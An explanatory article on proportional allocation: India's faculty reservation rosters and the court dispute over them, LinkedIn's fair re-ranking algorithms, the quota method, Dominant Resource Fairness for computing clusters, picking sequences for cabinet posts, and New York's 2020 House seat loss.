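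Replacements eventually help. When someone leaves a small department, the next position on the roster determines who can replace them. In a department with six posts, the first replacement is reserved for the Scheduled Castes, but none is reserved for the Scheduled Tribes until the eighth. If careers last 30 years, such a department replaces someone every five years on average, so the Tribes would get their first post after about 40 years.

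### The dispute of 2017–2019

In 2006, the University Grants Commission (UGC), the statutory body for standards in Indian universities, issued guidelines that made the whole university the unit for reserving posts, with a separate roster for each rank of teacher. According to an official answer in the Parliament Digital Library, the objection to department rosters was that they tended to result in single posts, or artificially small groups of posts, being created "in order to avoid reservation". The worry was reasonable, because a department with three posts reserves none, and an institution could split its departments until they were all that small.

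In 2016 two people seeking teaching posts at Banaras Hindu University asked the Allahabad High Court to make each department the unit for the hiring roster. The court ruled for them in *Vivekanand Tiwari And Anr. vs Union Of India And 5 Ors* (2017). The judges reasoned that posts in different subjects require different qualifications and that teachers cannot transfer between them, so holders of these posts never compete with each other. They also warned that a university-wide roster could leave some departments with only reserved posts and others with none. They struck down the UGC's clauses, the university's advertisement for teachers and its appointments under that advertisement.

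The UGC notified universities of the change on 5 March 2018, according to a speech in the Parliament Digital Library. *Reservation Roster System for SC/ST in Universities to be maintained* reproduces the new wording, which made the department or subject the unit for teachers at all levels. The minister confirmed the amendment in the Ministry of Human Resource Development's *Reservation System/Formula for Faculty* (2018) and said a committee had examined its effect on the reserved groups. In July the UGC asked universities to postpone recruitment, as Kerala University later stated in a case on Indian Kanoon.

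The Supreme Court rejected the government's appeal on 22 January 2019 and its request for a review on 27 February. Eight days later the President issued an ordinance that made the university, rather than the department, the unit for rosters again. The Ministry of Human Resource Development's *Calculating Vacancies* (2019) defends this by saying that department rosters would have caused a "grave miscarriage of justice". Parliament turned the ordinance into an Act in July, according to PRS Legislative Research. The state of Uttar Pradesh passed its own Act in 2021, according to a party's submission in a judgment on Verdictum. Rosters are still in everyday use. For example, the Supreme Court of India's *200 Points Model Reservation Roster* (2025) covers the court's own assistants and attendants.

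The arithmetic supports the ministry on the number of reserved posts, but the judges' worry about where those posts end up was also justified. In the example, the university could have satisfied both. Here is one way to divide the 120 posts, using the percentages that applied before 2019:

| Departments | Other Backward Classes | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes | Unreserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
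| 10 departments, each | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 departments, each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 departments, each | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 department | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All 20 together | 32 | 18 | 9 | 61 |

Every department and the university as a whole satisfy the quota rule, but this requires someone to plan all 20 departments together, which officials don't do when they read a roster from top to bottom.

### LinkedIn's condition and the greedy algorithm

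LinkedIn, the professional networking site, faced the same problem in its search tool for recruiters. A machine-learning model scores the people who match a search, and ranking them by score alone can push one gender down the list. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent*, describe how the company re-ranked the results. Let pᵢ be the share of the results that group i should have. Among the top k results, the number from group i should satisfy

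⌊pᵢ · k⌋ ≤ countₖ(i) ≤ ⌈pᵢ · k⌉ for every k.

This is the quota rule applied at every total. Geyik and colleagues consider the minimum more important than the maximum because it guarantees each group some representation no matter how early the recruiter stops reading.

As an instruction to an agent, the objective would be "show the best candidates first, but keep the groups in proportion however far the recruiter reads." An agent that followed it one result at a time would probably do what LinkedIn's greedy algorithm does at each position:

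1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, take the best-scoring candidate from those groups.
2. Otherwise, take the best-scoring candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

With four or more groups this can lead to a dead end. In the counterexample that Geyik and colleagues give, the two groups with the highest-scoring candidates take the first two places, and both of the others then need the third. Shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% produce this:

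| Position | Minimum for groups 1 and 2 | Minimum for groups 3 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 each | 0 each | group 4 has the best candidate |
| 2 | 0 each | 0 each | group 3 has the next best |
| 3 | 1 each | 0 each | groups 1 and 2 both need this place |

The first two choices met every minimum and maximum for their positions, but no choice at position 3 can meet all the limits there. The same conflict arises at post 14 between the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes.

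With three groups this can't happen. Suppose groups 1 and 2 both need position k + 1. After k positions they are short of their exact shares by remainders r₁ and r₂, so group 3 must be ahead of its own by r₁ + r₂. Group 3's maximum keeps this lead below one. But the running shares of groups 1 and 2 both reach a whole number at the next position, so r₁ + p₁ and r₂ + p₂ are each at least one. Then r₁ + r₂ is at least 2 − (p₁ + p₂), which is more than one because p₁ + p₂ is less than one, and this contradicts the limit on group 3's lead. With a fourth group, two groups can be ahead at once, as in the example, where groups 3 and 4 are each ahead by 0.8 after two positions.

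Four groups is not many. As Geyik and colleagues point out, combining three gender categories with three age bands already makes nine.

### The constrained sort

Their remedy is an algorithm that gives each candidate a deadline, the last place the candidate may occupy in the list. The algorithm increases the list length k until some group's minimum rises, then puts that group's best remaining candidate in the next empty place and sets the candidate's deadline to k. If several minimums rise together, the group whose candidate has the highest score goes first. The algorithm then moves the new candidate up past lower-scoring ones, as long as this doesn't push any of them beyond their deadlines.

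In the example with four groups, the minimums of groups 1 and 2 first rise at k = 3, so their best candidates take places 1 and 2 and may not fall below place 3. The minimums of groups 3 and 4 don't rise until k = 10. Group 4's candidate, who has the best score, can then move to the top, which pushes the other two down to places 2 and 3. Group 3's candidate can't also pass them and gets no higher than sixth. The greedy algorithm would have let the candidates from groups 3 and 4 both pass them.

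The constrained sort never misses a minimum because the minimums at position k add up to at most k:

Σ ⌊pᵢ · k⌋ ≤ Σ pᵢ · k = k.

An empty place is therefore always available when the next candidate needs one. But this proof covers only the minimums, and the algorithm can exceed the maximums. Suppose one group has a 40% share and the best candidates, and six other groups have 10% each. The large group's minimum rises at k = 3, 5, 8 and 10, and no other group's minimum rises before k = 10. The large group's candidates therefore take the first four places, though its maximum among the top four is two, and a recruiter who reads only the first few results would see only that group.

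### Balinski and Young's quota method

A list can satisfy the minimums and the maximums at every length, whatever the shares. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment*, credit Balinski and Young with first showing this in 1974 and 1975. Their quota method, the capped version of Jefferson's method from the Alabama case, gives position k to the group with the largest

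pᵢ / (aᵢ + 1)

among those below their maximum, where aᵢ is the number of places group i already has.

The formula is easier to understand through its reciprocal. Group i's running share reaches aᵢ + 1 at position (aᵢ + 1)/pᵢ, which is the deadline for its next place. The largest pᵢ/(aᵢ + 1) has the smallest reciprocal, so the quota method picks the group with the earliest deadline among those allowed another place.

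Geyik and colleagues devised the same rule as a more cautious version of their greedy algorithm. In their example, three groups have shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, and hold 5, 3 and 1 of the first nine places. The second group already has its maximum for a list of ten. The first group needs its sixth place by position 11, while the third doesn't need its second until position 14, so the first group gets position 10. Geyik and colleagues could not prove that this rule always meets the minimums, though it never failed in their simulations. Balinski and Young's proof that the quota method always meets them applies here, because the two rules are the same.

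The rule works because swapping places can turn any valid list into the method's own while keeping it valid. Suppose a valid list agrees with the quota method up to position k − 1. At position k the method picks group A, but the valid list has group B there and A's next place further down. If the two swap, A can take position k because it was below its maximum. B moves down to A's old place, which is no later than A's deadline, and B's deadline is at least as late as A's. The new list is therefore still valid and agrees with the method for one more position. The same swap can be repeated at each later disagreement.

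This assumes that a valid list exists. If places could be split, one would exist, because giving a fraction pᵢ of every place to group i would make all the running totals equal the exact shares. Cembrano and colleagues treat such lists as flows through a network of pipes, whose lower and upper limits are the running shares rounded down and up. If a network with whole-number limits can carry any flow within them, it can also carry one made of whole units, and here that flow is a valid list. The same argument shows that a university can always draw up a table like the one for the 20 departments, whatever their sizes.

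The quota method chooses which group gets the next place without using scores, except perhaps to break ties. The place then goes to the best remaining candidate from that group. LinkedIn also cared about scores, so the choice between the algorithms depended partly on how many good candidates each one moved down the list.

### Simulations and the test of 2018

Geyik and colleagues compared the algorithms on random data. For each number of groups from two to ten, they generated 100,000 sets of shares and ran ten tasks with each set. Every group had 100 candidates with random scores, and each algorithm produced a list of 100. None of the algorithms missed a minimum with up to three groups. Beyond three, the greedy algorithm missed minimums more often as the number of groups grew, while the constrained sort and the cautious rules still missed none. But the greedy algorithm's lists stayed closest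 to the ranking by score.

LinkedIn chose the greedy algorithm. It was the simplest, and the company only wanted to balance gender, which gave it no more than three groups. The target shares for each search were the genders' shares of everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. In a three-week experiment in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users, half saw re-ranked results and half saw the ranking by score:

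| | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which every gender met its minimum at every length | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worst-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's actual share to its target share, so these averages correspond to ratios of about 0.77 and 0.99. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all users of the tool.

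The greedy algorithm is proven to reach 100% with three groups as long as no group runs out of candidates. It fell short, probably because a group did run out in some searches.

A larger weakness is that LinkedIn counted inferred genders. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested how wrong labels affect the constrained sort. They took error rates from five algorithms that guess people's race or gender from data such as names or photographs, and applied them in simulations and to three real datasets. The errors often left rankings much closer to the original unfair ones than to the fair ones. In some cases re-ranking put a group at a disadvantage it hadn't had before. A ranking could meet its quotas for the inferred labels while the actual groups were still out of proportion. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred data unless it is extremely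 accurate.

It is unclear whether LinkedIn still ranks candidates this way, but algorithms of this type are available to other developers. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) list "Deterministic Reranking" among the methods in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. They could not find a clear statement in the documentation of what kinds of groups the method can handle. Users of a greedy algorithm need to know about the difference between three groups and four.

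### When the proportions change

The quota method relies on fixed shares. LinkedIn's shares were fixed for each search, but India's changed in 2019, and an agent that divides machines every night would have new shares whenever headcounts or requests change. Its objective might still require each team's running total of machines to stay within one machine of the sum of its exact shares so far.

If the agent knew all future shares, the network argument would still apply and the agent could always succeed. In *Online Proportional Apportionment*, Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2025) study the case where it doesn't know them. In their model, each round has its own shares and total, and earlier decisions can't be changed. Every claimant must get its exact share for that round rounded down or up, so a claimant with no share gets nothing.

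They take an example from Gölz and colleagues in which four parties compete for one seat per round:

| Round | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Seat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | party 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | party 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | party 3 or 4 |

By the third round, parties 3 and 4 have each built up 13/12 of a seat, so the quota rule requires each to get a seat, but there is only one. Choosing different winners earlier wouldn't help, because the later shares could always go to the parties that had missed out.

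Cembrano and colleagues prove that a method can keep every claimant's running total equal to its cumulative exact share, rounded down or up, only if there are at most three claimants. The same limit applies to methods that use lotteries. With n claimants, the best guarantee a deterministic method can give is that no claimant is ever more than (n − 1)/2 units ahead of or behind its cumulative exact share. A simple rule achieves this by giving each round's units to the claimants furthest behind once that round's shares are counted.

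The proof that no method does better uses shares chosen to force claimants apart. Three claimants, A, B and C, start level. In the first round, A and B are each due half a unit and A gets the unit, so A is half a unit ahead and B half a unit behind. In the next round, A is due ¾ of a unit and C is due ¼. Both are then a quarter behind before the unit is allocated, so whoever receives it will be ¾ ahead. Repeating this between the two claimants furthest ahead, and then between the two furthest behind, brings the gaps arbitrarily close to one unit. With more claimants, the same construction produces larger gaps.

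In this worst case, the shares change in response to the agent's earlier choices. Ordinary changes in headcount won't respond that way, but teams that can see the running totals and time their requests might come closer to the worst case.

The limit of (n − 1)/2 grows quickly, reaching 9.5 machines for 20 teams. Much of this comes from the condition that a claimant with no share in a round gets nothing. Cembrano and colleagues compare their problem with an older one about refilling leaky buckets, where any bucket can get water, even one that has not just leaked. There the worst shortfall is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 2.6 units for 20 buckets. An agent could therefore keep shortfalls much smaller if it can give a team an overdue machine on a night when the team hasn't asked for one, provided the team can use it that night.

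The best rule for changing shares is not the best for fixed ones. Suppose three claimants each have a fixed share of 49/150 and two each have a fixed share of 1/100. After 41 rounds of one unit each, the rule for changing shares has given them 13, 13, 13, 1 and 1 units. The next unit goes to one of the large claimants. At round 43, the other two large claimants each have 13 units and a running share of 14.05, so the quota rule requires that each get another unit, but only one is available. The quota method would have avoided this by making the small claimants wait.

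## Computing clusters and cabinet posts: dividing unlike resources

In the cases so far, one unit was as good as another, so counting units showed who had gained or lost. Counting doesn't work when the resources differ. A team whose jobs need memory gains nothing from an extra processor, and a party may prefer one important ministry to two minor ones. Comparing divisions of unlike resources requires knowing what each claimant values. Economists represent these preferences with a utility function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every bundle of resources that claimant i might receive.

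### Conditions for unlike resources

Five conditions appear throughout the literature on fair division. Here Aᵢ is claimant i's bundle and n is the number of claimants:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Every claimant gets at least 1/n of the value it places on all the resources together. |
| Envy-freeness | No claimant values another's bundle more than its own: uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ). |
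| Pareto efficiency | No other division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. |
| Equal-split guarantee | Every claimant does at least as well as it would with 1/n of each resource. |
| Resource monotonicity | Adding resources leaves no claimant worse off. |

Proportionality and the equal-split guarantee are often equivalent. If a job needs processors and memory in a fixed ratio, 1/n of the cluster runs 1/n as many jobs. But a ministry can't be divided, so only proportionality makes sense for whole items.

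Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, separates conditions that apply to one division at a time, like the first four, from those that compare divisions, like the last. He bases resource monotonicity on solidarity, the principle that if circumstances change and none of the claimants is responsible, they should all gain or all lose. When the resources are identical units, resource monotonicity reduces to house monotonicity, which the Alabama paradox violates.

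### Sharing processors and memory

Cluster software such as Hadoop used to avoid the problem by cutting machines into slots, each with a fixed amount of processor time and memory, and then dividing the slots. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) points out that this wastes resources when users need the two in different proportions.

Another natural idea is to add up each user's percentages of all the resources and make the sums equal. The slides for a talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, show how this can fail. A cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs two processors and 2 GB, and each of the second user's needs one processor and 2 GB. Equal sums give the first user 15 tasks and the second 20. The first user could run 17.5 tasks on its own half of the cluster, so it would do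 better not to share.

In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed comparing users by one resource each. A user's dominant resource is the one for which its tasks need the largest fraction of the total supply, and the user's dominant share is the fraction of that resource it receives. Dominant Resource Fairness, or DRF, makes the dominant shares equal and as large as possible. In the cluster above, it gives each user 17.5 tasks.

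Their main example has 9 processors, 18 GB of memory and two users:

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs per task | 1 processor, 4 GB | 3 processors, 1 GB |
| Fraction of all processors per task | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Fraction of all memory per task | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Dominant resource | memory | processors |
| Tasks under DRF | 3 | 2 |
| Resources received | 3 processors, 12 GB | 6 processors, 2 GB |
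| Dominant share | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Parkes and colleagues give a formula for the common dominant share. Let dᵢᵣ be the fraction of resource r that user i's task needs, divided by the fraction of its dominant resource that the task needs. User 1 then has ½ for processors and 1 for memory, and user 2 has 1 and ⅙. A dominant share of x uses up a fraction x · Σ dᵢᵣ of resource r, so the largest possible share is

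x = 1 / maxᵣ Σᵢ dᵢᵣ.

The sums here are 1½ for processors and 1⅙ for memory, so x is 1/1½, or ⅔.

Three of the conditions follow if every user needs some of every resource. No dᵢᵣ is larger than one, so no sum is larger than n and x is at least 1/n, which is the equal-split guarantee. Nobody envies anyone because each user has a fraction x of the resource that matters most to it, and no other user has a larger fraction of any resource. The division is efficient because at least one resource has run out, so nobody can run more tasks without taking some of it from somebody else.

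DRF is also strategyproof, meaning a user can't gain by misreporting what their tasks need. *Strategyproof Allocation of Multidimensional Tasks on Clusters* (Psomas, 2014) illustrates why this matters in practice with a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. The company soon found that users were adding infinite loops to their code.

Economists would usually propose giving each user half of everything and letting them trade at market prices. In the example, this gives user 1 about 4.09 tasks and user 2 about 1.64. But if user 2 claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1 GB, it gets enough for 1.8 tasks. Under DRF, the same lie would not let it run any more tasks.

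### Doubling the memory

Suppose the two users are teams, and a designer tells an agent to "give every team the same share of whatever it needs most." If somebody then doubles the cluster's memory to 36 GB, the agent takes processors from the second team and gives them to the first. The first team's tasks rise from 3 to 4.5, and the second team's fall from 2 to 1.5.

Each of user 1's tasks used to take 2/9 of the memory. After the upgrade it takes 1/9, the same as its fraction of the processors, so three tasks give user 1 a dominant share of only one third, while user 2 still has two thirds. To make the shares equal again, DRF has to move processors from user 2 to user 1 until each has half.

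The new memory was no use to anyone in itself. The cluster already had 4 GB idle, and a shortage of processors was what limited the number of tasks. With M gigabytes, as long as processors are the resource that runs out and memory is user 1's dominant resource, the numbers of tasks are

9M / (M + 36) for user 1 and 108 / (M + 36) for user 2.

User 2's number falls as M grows:

| Memory | User 1's tasks | User 2's tasks | Idle memory |
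|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 GB |
| 18 GB | 3 | 2 | 4 GB |
| 36 GB | 4.5 | 1.5 | 16.5 GB |
| 72 GB | 4.5 | 1.5 | 52.5 GB |

Adding memory beyond 36 GB makes no difference, because processors are then user 1's dominant resource too. User 2 does best with about 10.4 GB, so it would gain if a fault disabled 7 GB of the original 18. An agent acting for user 2 would have a reason not to report new memory.

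This example uses fractional tasks for convenience. In a cluster ten times as large, the allocation changes from 30 and 20 whole tasks to 45 and 15.

### Why every efficient rule with the guarantee has this problem

The slides by Ghodsi and colleagues state that no rule can combine resource monotonicity with the equal-split guarantee and Pareto efficiency. An economics paper, *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988), had already proved this for fair division in general. The same two users are enough to show it. Consider three clusters and what each user could do with half of each:

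| Cluster | User 1 with half | User 2 with half | Left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 processors, 36 GB | 4.5 tasks | 1.5 tasks | no processors |
| 54 processors, 18 GB | 2.25 tasks | 9 tasks | no memory |
| 9 processors, 18 GB | 2.25 tasks | 1.5 tasks | 2.25 processors and 7.5 GB |

In the first cluster, the guarantee gives the users at least 4.5 and 1.5 tasks. These take all nine processors, so neither user can have more. In the second, the guaranteed 2.25 and 9 tasks take all the memory, so again neither can have more.

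The third cluster is the original one. Adding memory turns it into the first cluster, where user 2 runs 1.5 tasks. A resource-monotone rule never makes a user worse off when resources are added, so it can give user 2 at most 1.5 tasks in the original cluster. Adding processors turns the original cluster into the second, so user 1 can likewise have at most 2.25 tasks. The rule is therefore inefficient, because 2.25 and 1.5 tasks leave both processors and memory idle, and both users would be better off with 3 and 2.

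This argument uses the guarantee only in the first two clusters, where an equal split is already efficient, so a weaker condition is enough. Maniquet and Sprumont (2000), in *On resource monotonicity in the fair division problem*, proved the conflict for a rule that must recommend an equal split whenever that split is efficient. A designer therefore can't avoid the conflict by relaxing the guarantee where an equal split is inefficient. The market rule has the same problem as DRF, although the loss is smaller here, with user 2 dropping from 1.64 tasks to 1.5 when the memory doubles.

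One of the three conditions has to go, and a simple rule exists for each choice:

| Rule | Tasks with 18 GB | Tasks with 36 GB | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 3 and 2 | 4.5 and 1.5 | resource monotonicity |
| DRF with shares measured against the old totals | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | equal-split guarantee |
| A fixed half for each user | 2.25 and 1.5 | 4.5 and 1.5 | efficiency |

The second rule works for the same reason as the repair in the Alabama case. DRF measures each user's share against totals that change with the budget, so a budget change can make a user look over-served. If the agent keeps measuring against 9 processors and 18 GB, three of user 1's tasks always count the same as two of user 2's. Adding resources can then only raise both users' task counts together or leave them unchanged.

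User 1 could object that it runs only three tasks, when half of the new cluster would let it run 4.5. How much this matters depends on who owns the machines. Parkes and colleagues consider the guarantee appropriate when every user has contributed an equal amount. A user that could withdraw its half has a strong claim to do at least as well by staying. Teams in one company usually can't withdraw anything, so User 2's complaint seems stronger there, because User 2 lost a quarter of its work to an upgrade that relieved no shortage.

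### DRF in schedulers

DRF has been in practical use for over a decade. Psomas reports that it was running on thousands of machines at Twitter as part of the resource manager Mesos. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design document for a cluster scheduler, applies the rule to processors, memory and GPUs, so it covers the resources AI jobs use. The scheduler calculates each job's largest share of any resource, then runs the next task from the job whose largest share is smallest.

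If the scheduler counts shares by job, each job is a separate claimant, even when one team owns several. A team that submits its work as two jobs then has two dominant shares for the scheduler to raise, much as a party gains by splitting under Adams's method. Unless another rule limits each team's total, the guarantee protects only individual jobs.

Real clusters also consist of separate machines. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) splits the 9 processors and 18 GB between two servers, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. Each of user 1's tasks needs one processor and 4 GB, so each server can run only one of them, although DRF allocates user 1 three. An agent that looks only at the totals would promise tasks that the cluster can't run. Wang and colleagues adapted the rule to separate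 servers and kept efficiency, envy-freeness and strategyproofness, but the guarantee holds only in a weak sense.

Further conflicts arise when users gain nothing from part of a task. Parkes and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can then combine efficiency with the equal-split guarantee. Nor can one combine efficiency with a limit on envy, which requires that any user's envy of another would disappear if the other gave up one task's worth of resources. Their own rule hands out tasks one at a time, each time keeping the largest share that any user holds as small as possible. It is not strategyproof, but it satisfies the other three conditions.

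### Cabinet posts

Parties in a coalition government usually differ in size and have to divide the ministries among themselves. One way is for each party in turn to pick its favorite remaining post, with larger parties getting more turns. Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021), in *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division*, mention that Northern Ireland and Denmark have used this method, called a picking sequence. A party reveals only the posts it picks, not its full list of preferences.

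Any divisor method can set the order in which parties choose cabinet posts. The method divides each party's weight, such as its number of seats, by a series of divisors, and the parties take turns in order of the resulting numbers, from largest to smallest. Hamilton's method can't set an order because of the Alabama paradox, in which increasing the total number of posts can reduce the number a party receives.

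Chakraborty and colleagues prove that every divisor method stays resource monotone with unlike items. If a government creates a sixth ministry, the order of the first five turns doesn't change and one more turn follows. At each of those first five turns, every post that was available before is still available. A party either takes the same post as before or takes one that was not available at that turn before, which leaves more of the old posts for the others. So no party does worse at any of its turns. (This assumes that parties always take their favourite among the posts left, and that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its posts.)

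### A larger party with worse posts

One would also expect a party not to suffer from having more seats. Weight monotonicity requires that raising a claimant's weight never leaves that claimant worse off. Picking sequences satisfy it with two parties, but Chakraborty and colleagues found that all five traditional divisor methods can fail with three. Their counterexample has five posts, which the parties value like this:

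| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Party B | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Party C | 0 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose a designer tells an agent to "give the parties turns in proportion to their seats, and let each take the best post left." The agent uses Jefferson's method. With weights of 9, 5 and 4, party A gets posts worth 25. If A's weight rises to 11 and nothing else changes, the agent gives it posts worth only 19:

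| Turn | Weights 9, 5 and 4 | Weights 11, 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A takes post 1, worth 10 | A takes post 1, worth 10 |
| 2 | B takes post 2 | A takes post 2, worth 9 |
| 3 | A takes post 3, worth 8 | B takes post 4 |
| 4 | C takes post 5 | C takes post 3 |
| 5 | A takes post 4, worth 7 | A takes post 5, worth 0 |
| A's total | 25 | 19 |

A has three turns in both cases, but its second turn comes earlier when its weight is 11. It uses that turn to take post 2, which is worth one more to it than post 3. B, which wanted post 2, now takes post 4, and C takes post 3 instead of post 5. A gains one on its second post and loses seven on its third.

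The same two orders arise under Webster's method if A's weight rises from 14 to 16. For Adams's, Dean's and Hill's methods, which give every party one turn before any party gets a second, Chakraborty and colleagues add three posts that all the parties value highly. Each party takes one of these, and the example then continues as before.

With only two parties, an earlier turn can't backfire like this, because a party never loses more from its rival's changed picks than it gains by picking earlier. A lost so much by taking post 2 because B then took its second choice, a post A would otherwise have gotten, and C took the other.

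A could have protected itself if it knew what the others wanted. Nobody else values post 1 much, so A can take posts 2 and 3 first. B then takes post 4, C takes post 5, and A gets post 1 at the end, for a total of 27. The same plan also gives A 27 with the smaller weight. Picking the best post available is therefore a poor strategy for an agent that represents a party and can predict the others' choices. Anyone testing for weight monotonicity should also state whether the parties pick honestly, since the failure may disappear or change when they don't.

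### Maximising the product of utilities

Instead of giving parties turns, an agent could ask them for their valuations and look for the best division directly. Maximum Nash welfare, a well-known objective of this kind, maximises the product of the claimants' utilities. With unequal weights, the objective becomes

u₁(A₁)^w₁ × u₂(A₂)^w₂ × … × uₙ(Aₙ)^wₙ.

Multiplying the claimants' utilities favours balanced divisions, because raising one claimant's utility from 2 to 4 doubles the product, while raising another's from 8 to 10 increases it by only a quarter. A claimant can't gain by doubling all the utilities it reports, because that doubles the product for every division.

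This objective is weight monotone. If party A's weight rises by 2, each division's score is multiplied by the square of A's utility in that division. The multiplier is larger for divisions that are better for A, so the winning division can't change to one that is worse for A. In the example with five posts, weights of 9, 5 and 4 give A posts 1 and 3, worth 18. When its weight rises to 11, A also gets post 2, for a total of 27.

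But the objective is not resource monotone, even with equal weights. Chakraborty and colleagues give this example:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Party B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the first three posts, the best division gives A posts 1 and 3 and B post 2, for utilities of 5 and 2 and a product of 10. When the fourth post arrives, the best division gives A posts 3 and 4 and B posts 1 and 2, for utilities of 4 and 4 and a product of 16. A has lost its favourite post because the government created another one. If A had kept posts 1 and 3 and B had received the new post, the product would have been 15.

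Indivisibility causes this failure. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a result by Segal-Halevi and Sziklai that maximum Nash welfare is resource monotone when the parties can share every item in any proportion. That result concerns claimants whose values for separate items add up, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. The cluster's users couldn't add the value of a processor to the value of a gigabyte, since each was useless without the other.

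A designer who chooses between turns and the product is therefore choosing which kind of change may hurt a claimant. Turns are safer if the list of posts changes often and the weights rarely do. The product is better suited to weights that change often and a list that rarely does, provided that the parties are willing to report their valuations honestly.

A rule can avoid both failures if it only has to be monotone. Giving every post to the same party is monotone, and so is letting the parties take turns in a fixed order regardless of size. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether any rule can satisfy the monotonicity conditions and also meet a reasonable standard of fairness.

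### Envy and proportion, up to one item

When items cannot be divided, no rule can always meet the ordinary standards of fairness. If there is one ministry that every party wants, the others will envy the party that gets it. Researchers therefore allow an error of one item, in one of two natural ways. Let W be the sum of the weights and M the set of all items.

Weighted envy-freeness up to one item (WEF1) compares claimants in pairs. For any i and j, it must be possible to remove at most one item from j's bundle so that i no longer envies what is left, allowing for their weights:

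uᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ without the item)/wⱼ.

Weighted proportionality up to one item (WPROP1) compares each claimant with its fair share of everything. Adding at most one more item to i's bundle must bring it up to that share:

uᵢ(Aᵢ) + uᵢ(the added item) ≥ (wᵢ/W) · uᵢ(M).

When the weights are equal, any division that meets the first condition also meets the second, but when they are unequal the two conditions can conflict. Suppose five parties, one with 60 seats and four with 10 each, divide five posts that they all value equally.

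No division of the posts satisfies both WEF1 and WPROP1. WEF1 requires that every party get exactly one post. If one party had two, another would have none, and would still envy the first party after one of its posts was removed. WPROP1 requires that the largest party get at least two, because its fair share is three and the condition allows a shortfall of only one post.

Among divisor methods, only Adams's always satisfies WEF1 and only Jefferson's always satisfies WPROP1. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a picking order guarantees WPROP1 exactly when no claimant is ever more than one turn short of its exact share of the turns taken so far, a condition close to the rule for rosters. Jefferson's method never leaves a claimant below its exact share rounded down, so it meets this condition.

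Here is how the main rules compare:

| Rule | Resource monotone | Weight monotone with three claimants | WEF1 | WPROP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | no | yes | no |
| Jefferson | yes | no | no | yes |
| Webster, Hill and Dean | yes | no | no | no |
| Quota method | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted Nash welfare | no | yes | no | no |

All of them satisfy a weaker version of WEF1, in which either removing one item from j's bundle or adding a copy of that item to i's bundle eliminates i's weighted envy of j.

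The quota method, Balinski and Young's capped version of Jefferson's, also violates a condition on new claimants. Chakraborty and colleagues require that a new claimant never make an existing one better off. They call this population monotonicity, although it differs from the condition of the same name for changing claims. Divisor methods satisfy it. In the paper's counterexample for the quota method, a newcomer takes the turn of a party that wanted the same post as the largest party. The newcomer wants a different post, so the largest party gets the one it would otherwise have lost.

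Counting the "yes" entries in this table would be a poor way to choose a method. In the example with five posts, Adams's method gives one to each party, and so does weighted Nash welfare, because a party with nothing would make the product zero. Jefferson's method gives all five to the largest party, because its fifth number, 60/5, is still larger than 10. Each result satisfies the condition that its method guarantees. The quota method and Webster's both give the largest party three posts and two of the small parties one each. Most people would probably prefer that division, but Webster's method guarantees neither condition.

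## New York, 2020: 89 residents short, and the proposal to use a lottery

After the 2020 census, New York lost its 27th seat in the House of Representatives. The census counted 20,215,751 people in the state, which made its exact share 26.56 of the 435 seats. Gölz and colleagues report that 89 more residents would have let New York keep the seat, and that it would probably have done so if not for distortions in who responded to the census.

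Hill's method rounds a quotient between 26 and 27 up once it passes √(26 × 27), or about 26.495. New York's exact share was above that. But the divisor that made the seats add up to 435 was slightly larger than the average of 761,169 people per seat, which put New York's quotient just below the threshold.

Another method would have moved the threshold without removing it. A fixed rule assigns whole seats, so at some point between a population that gets 26 seats and one that gets 27, a single additional resident must add a seat. For hundreds of thousands of residents on either side of that point, adding one more does not change the seat count.

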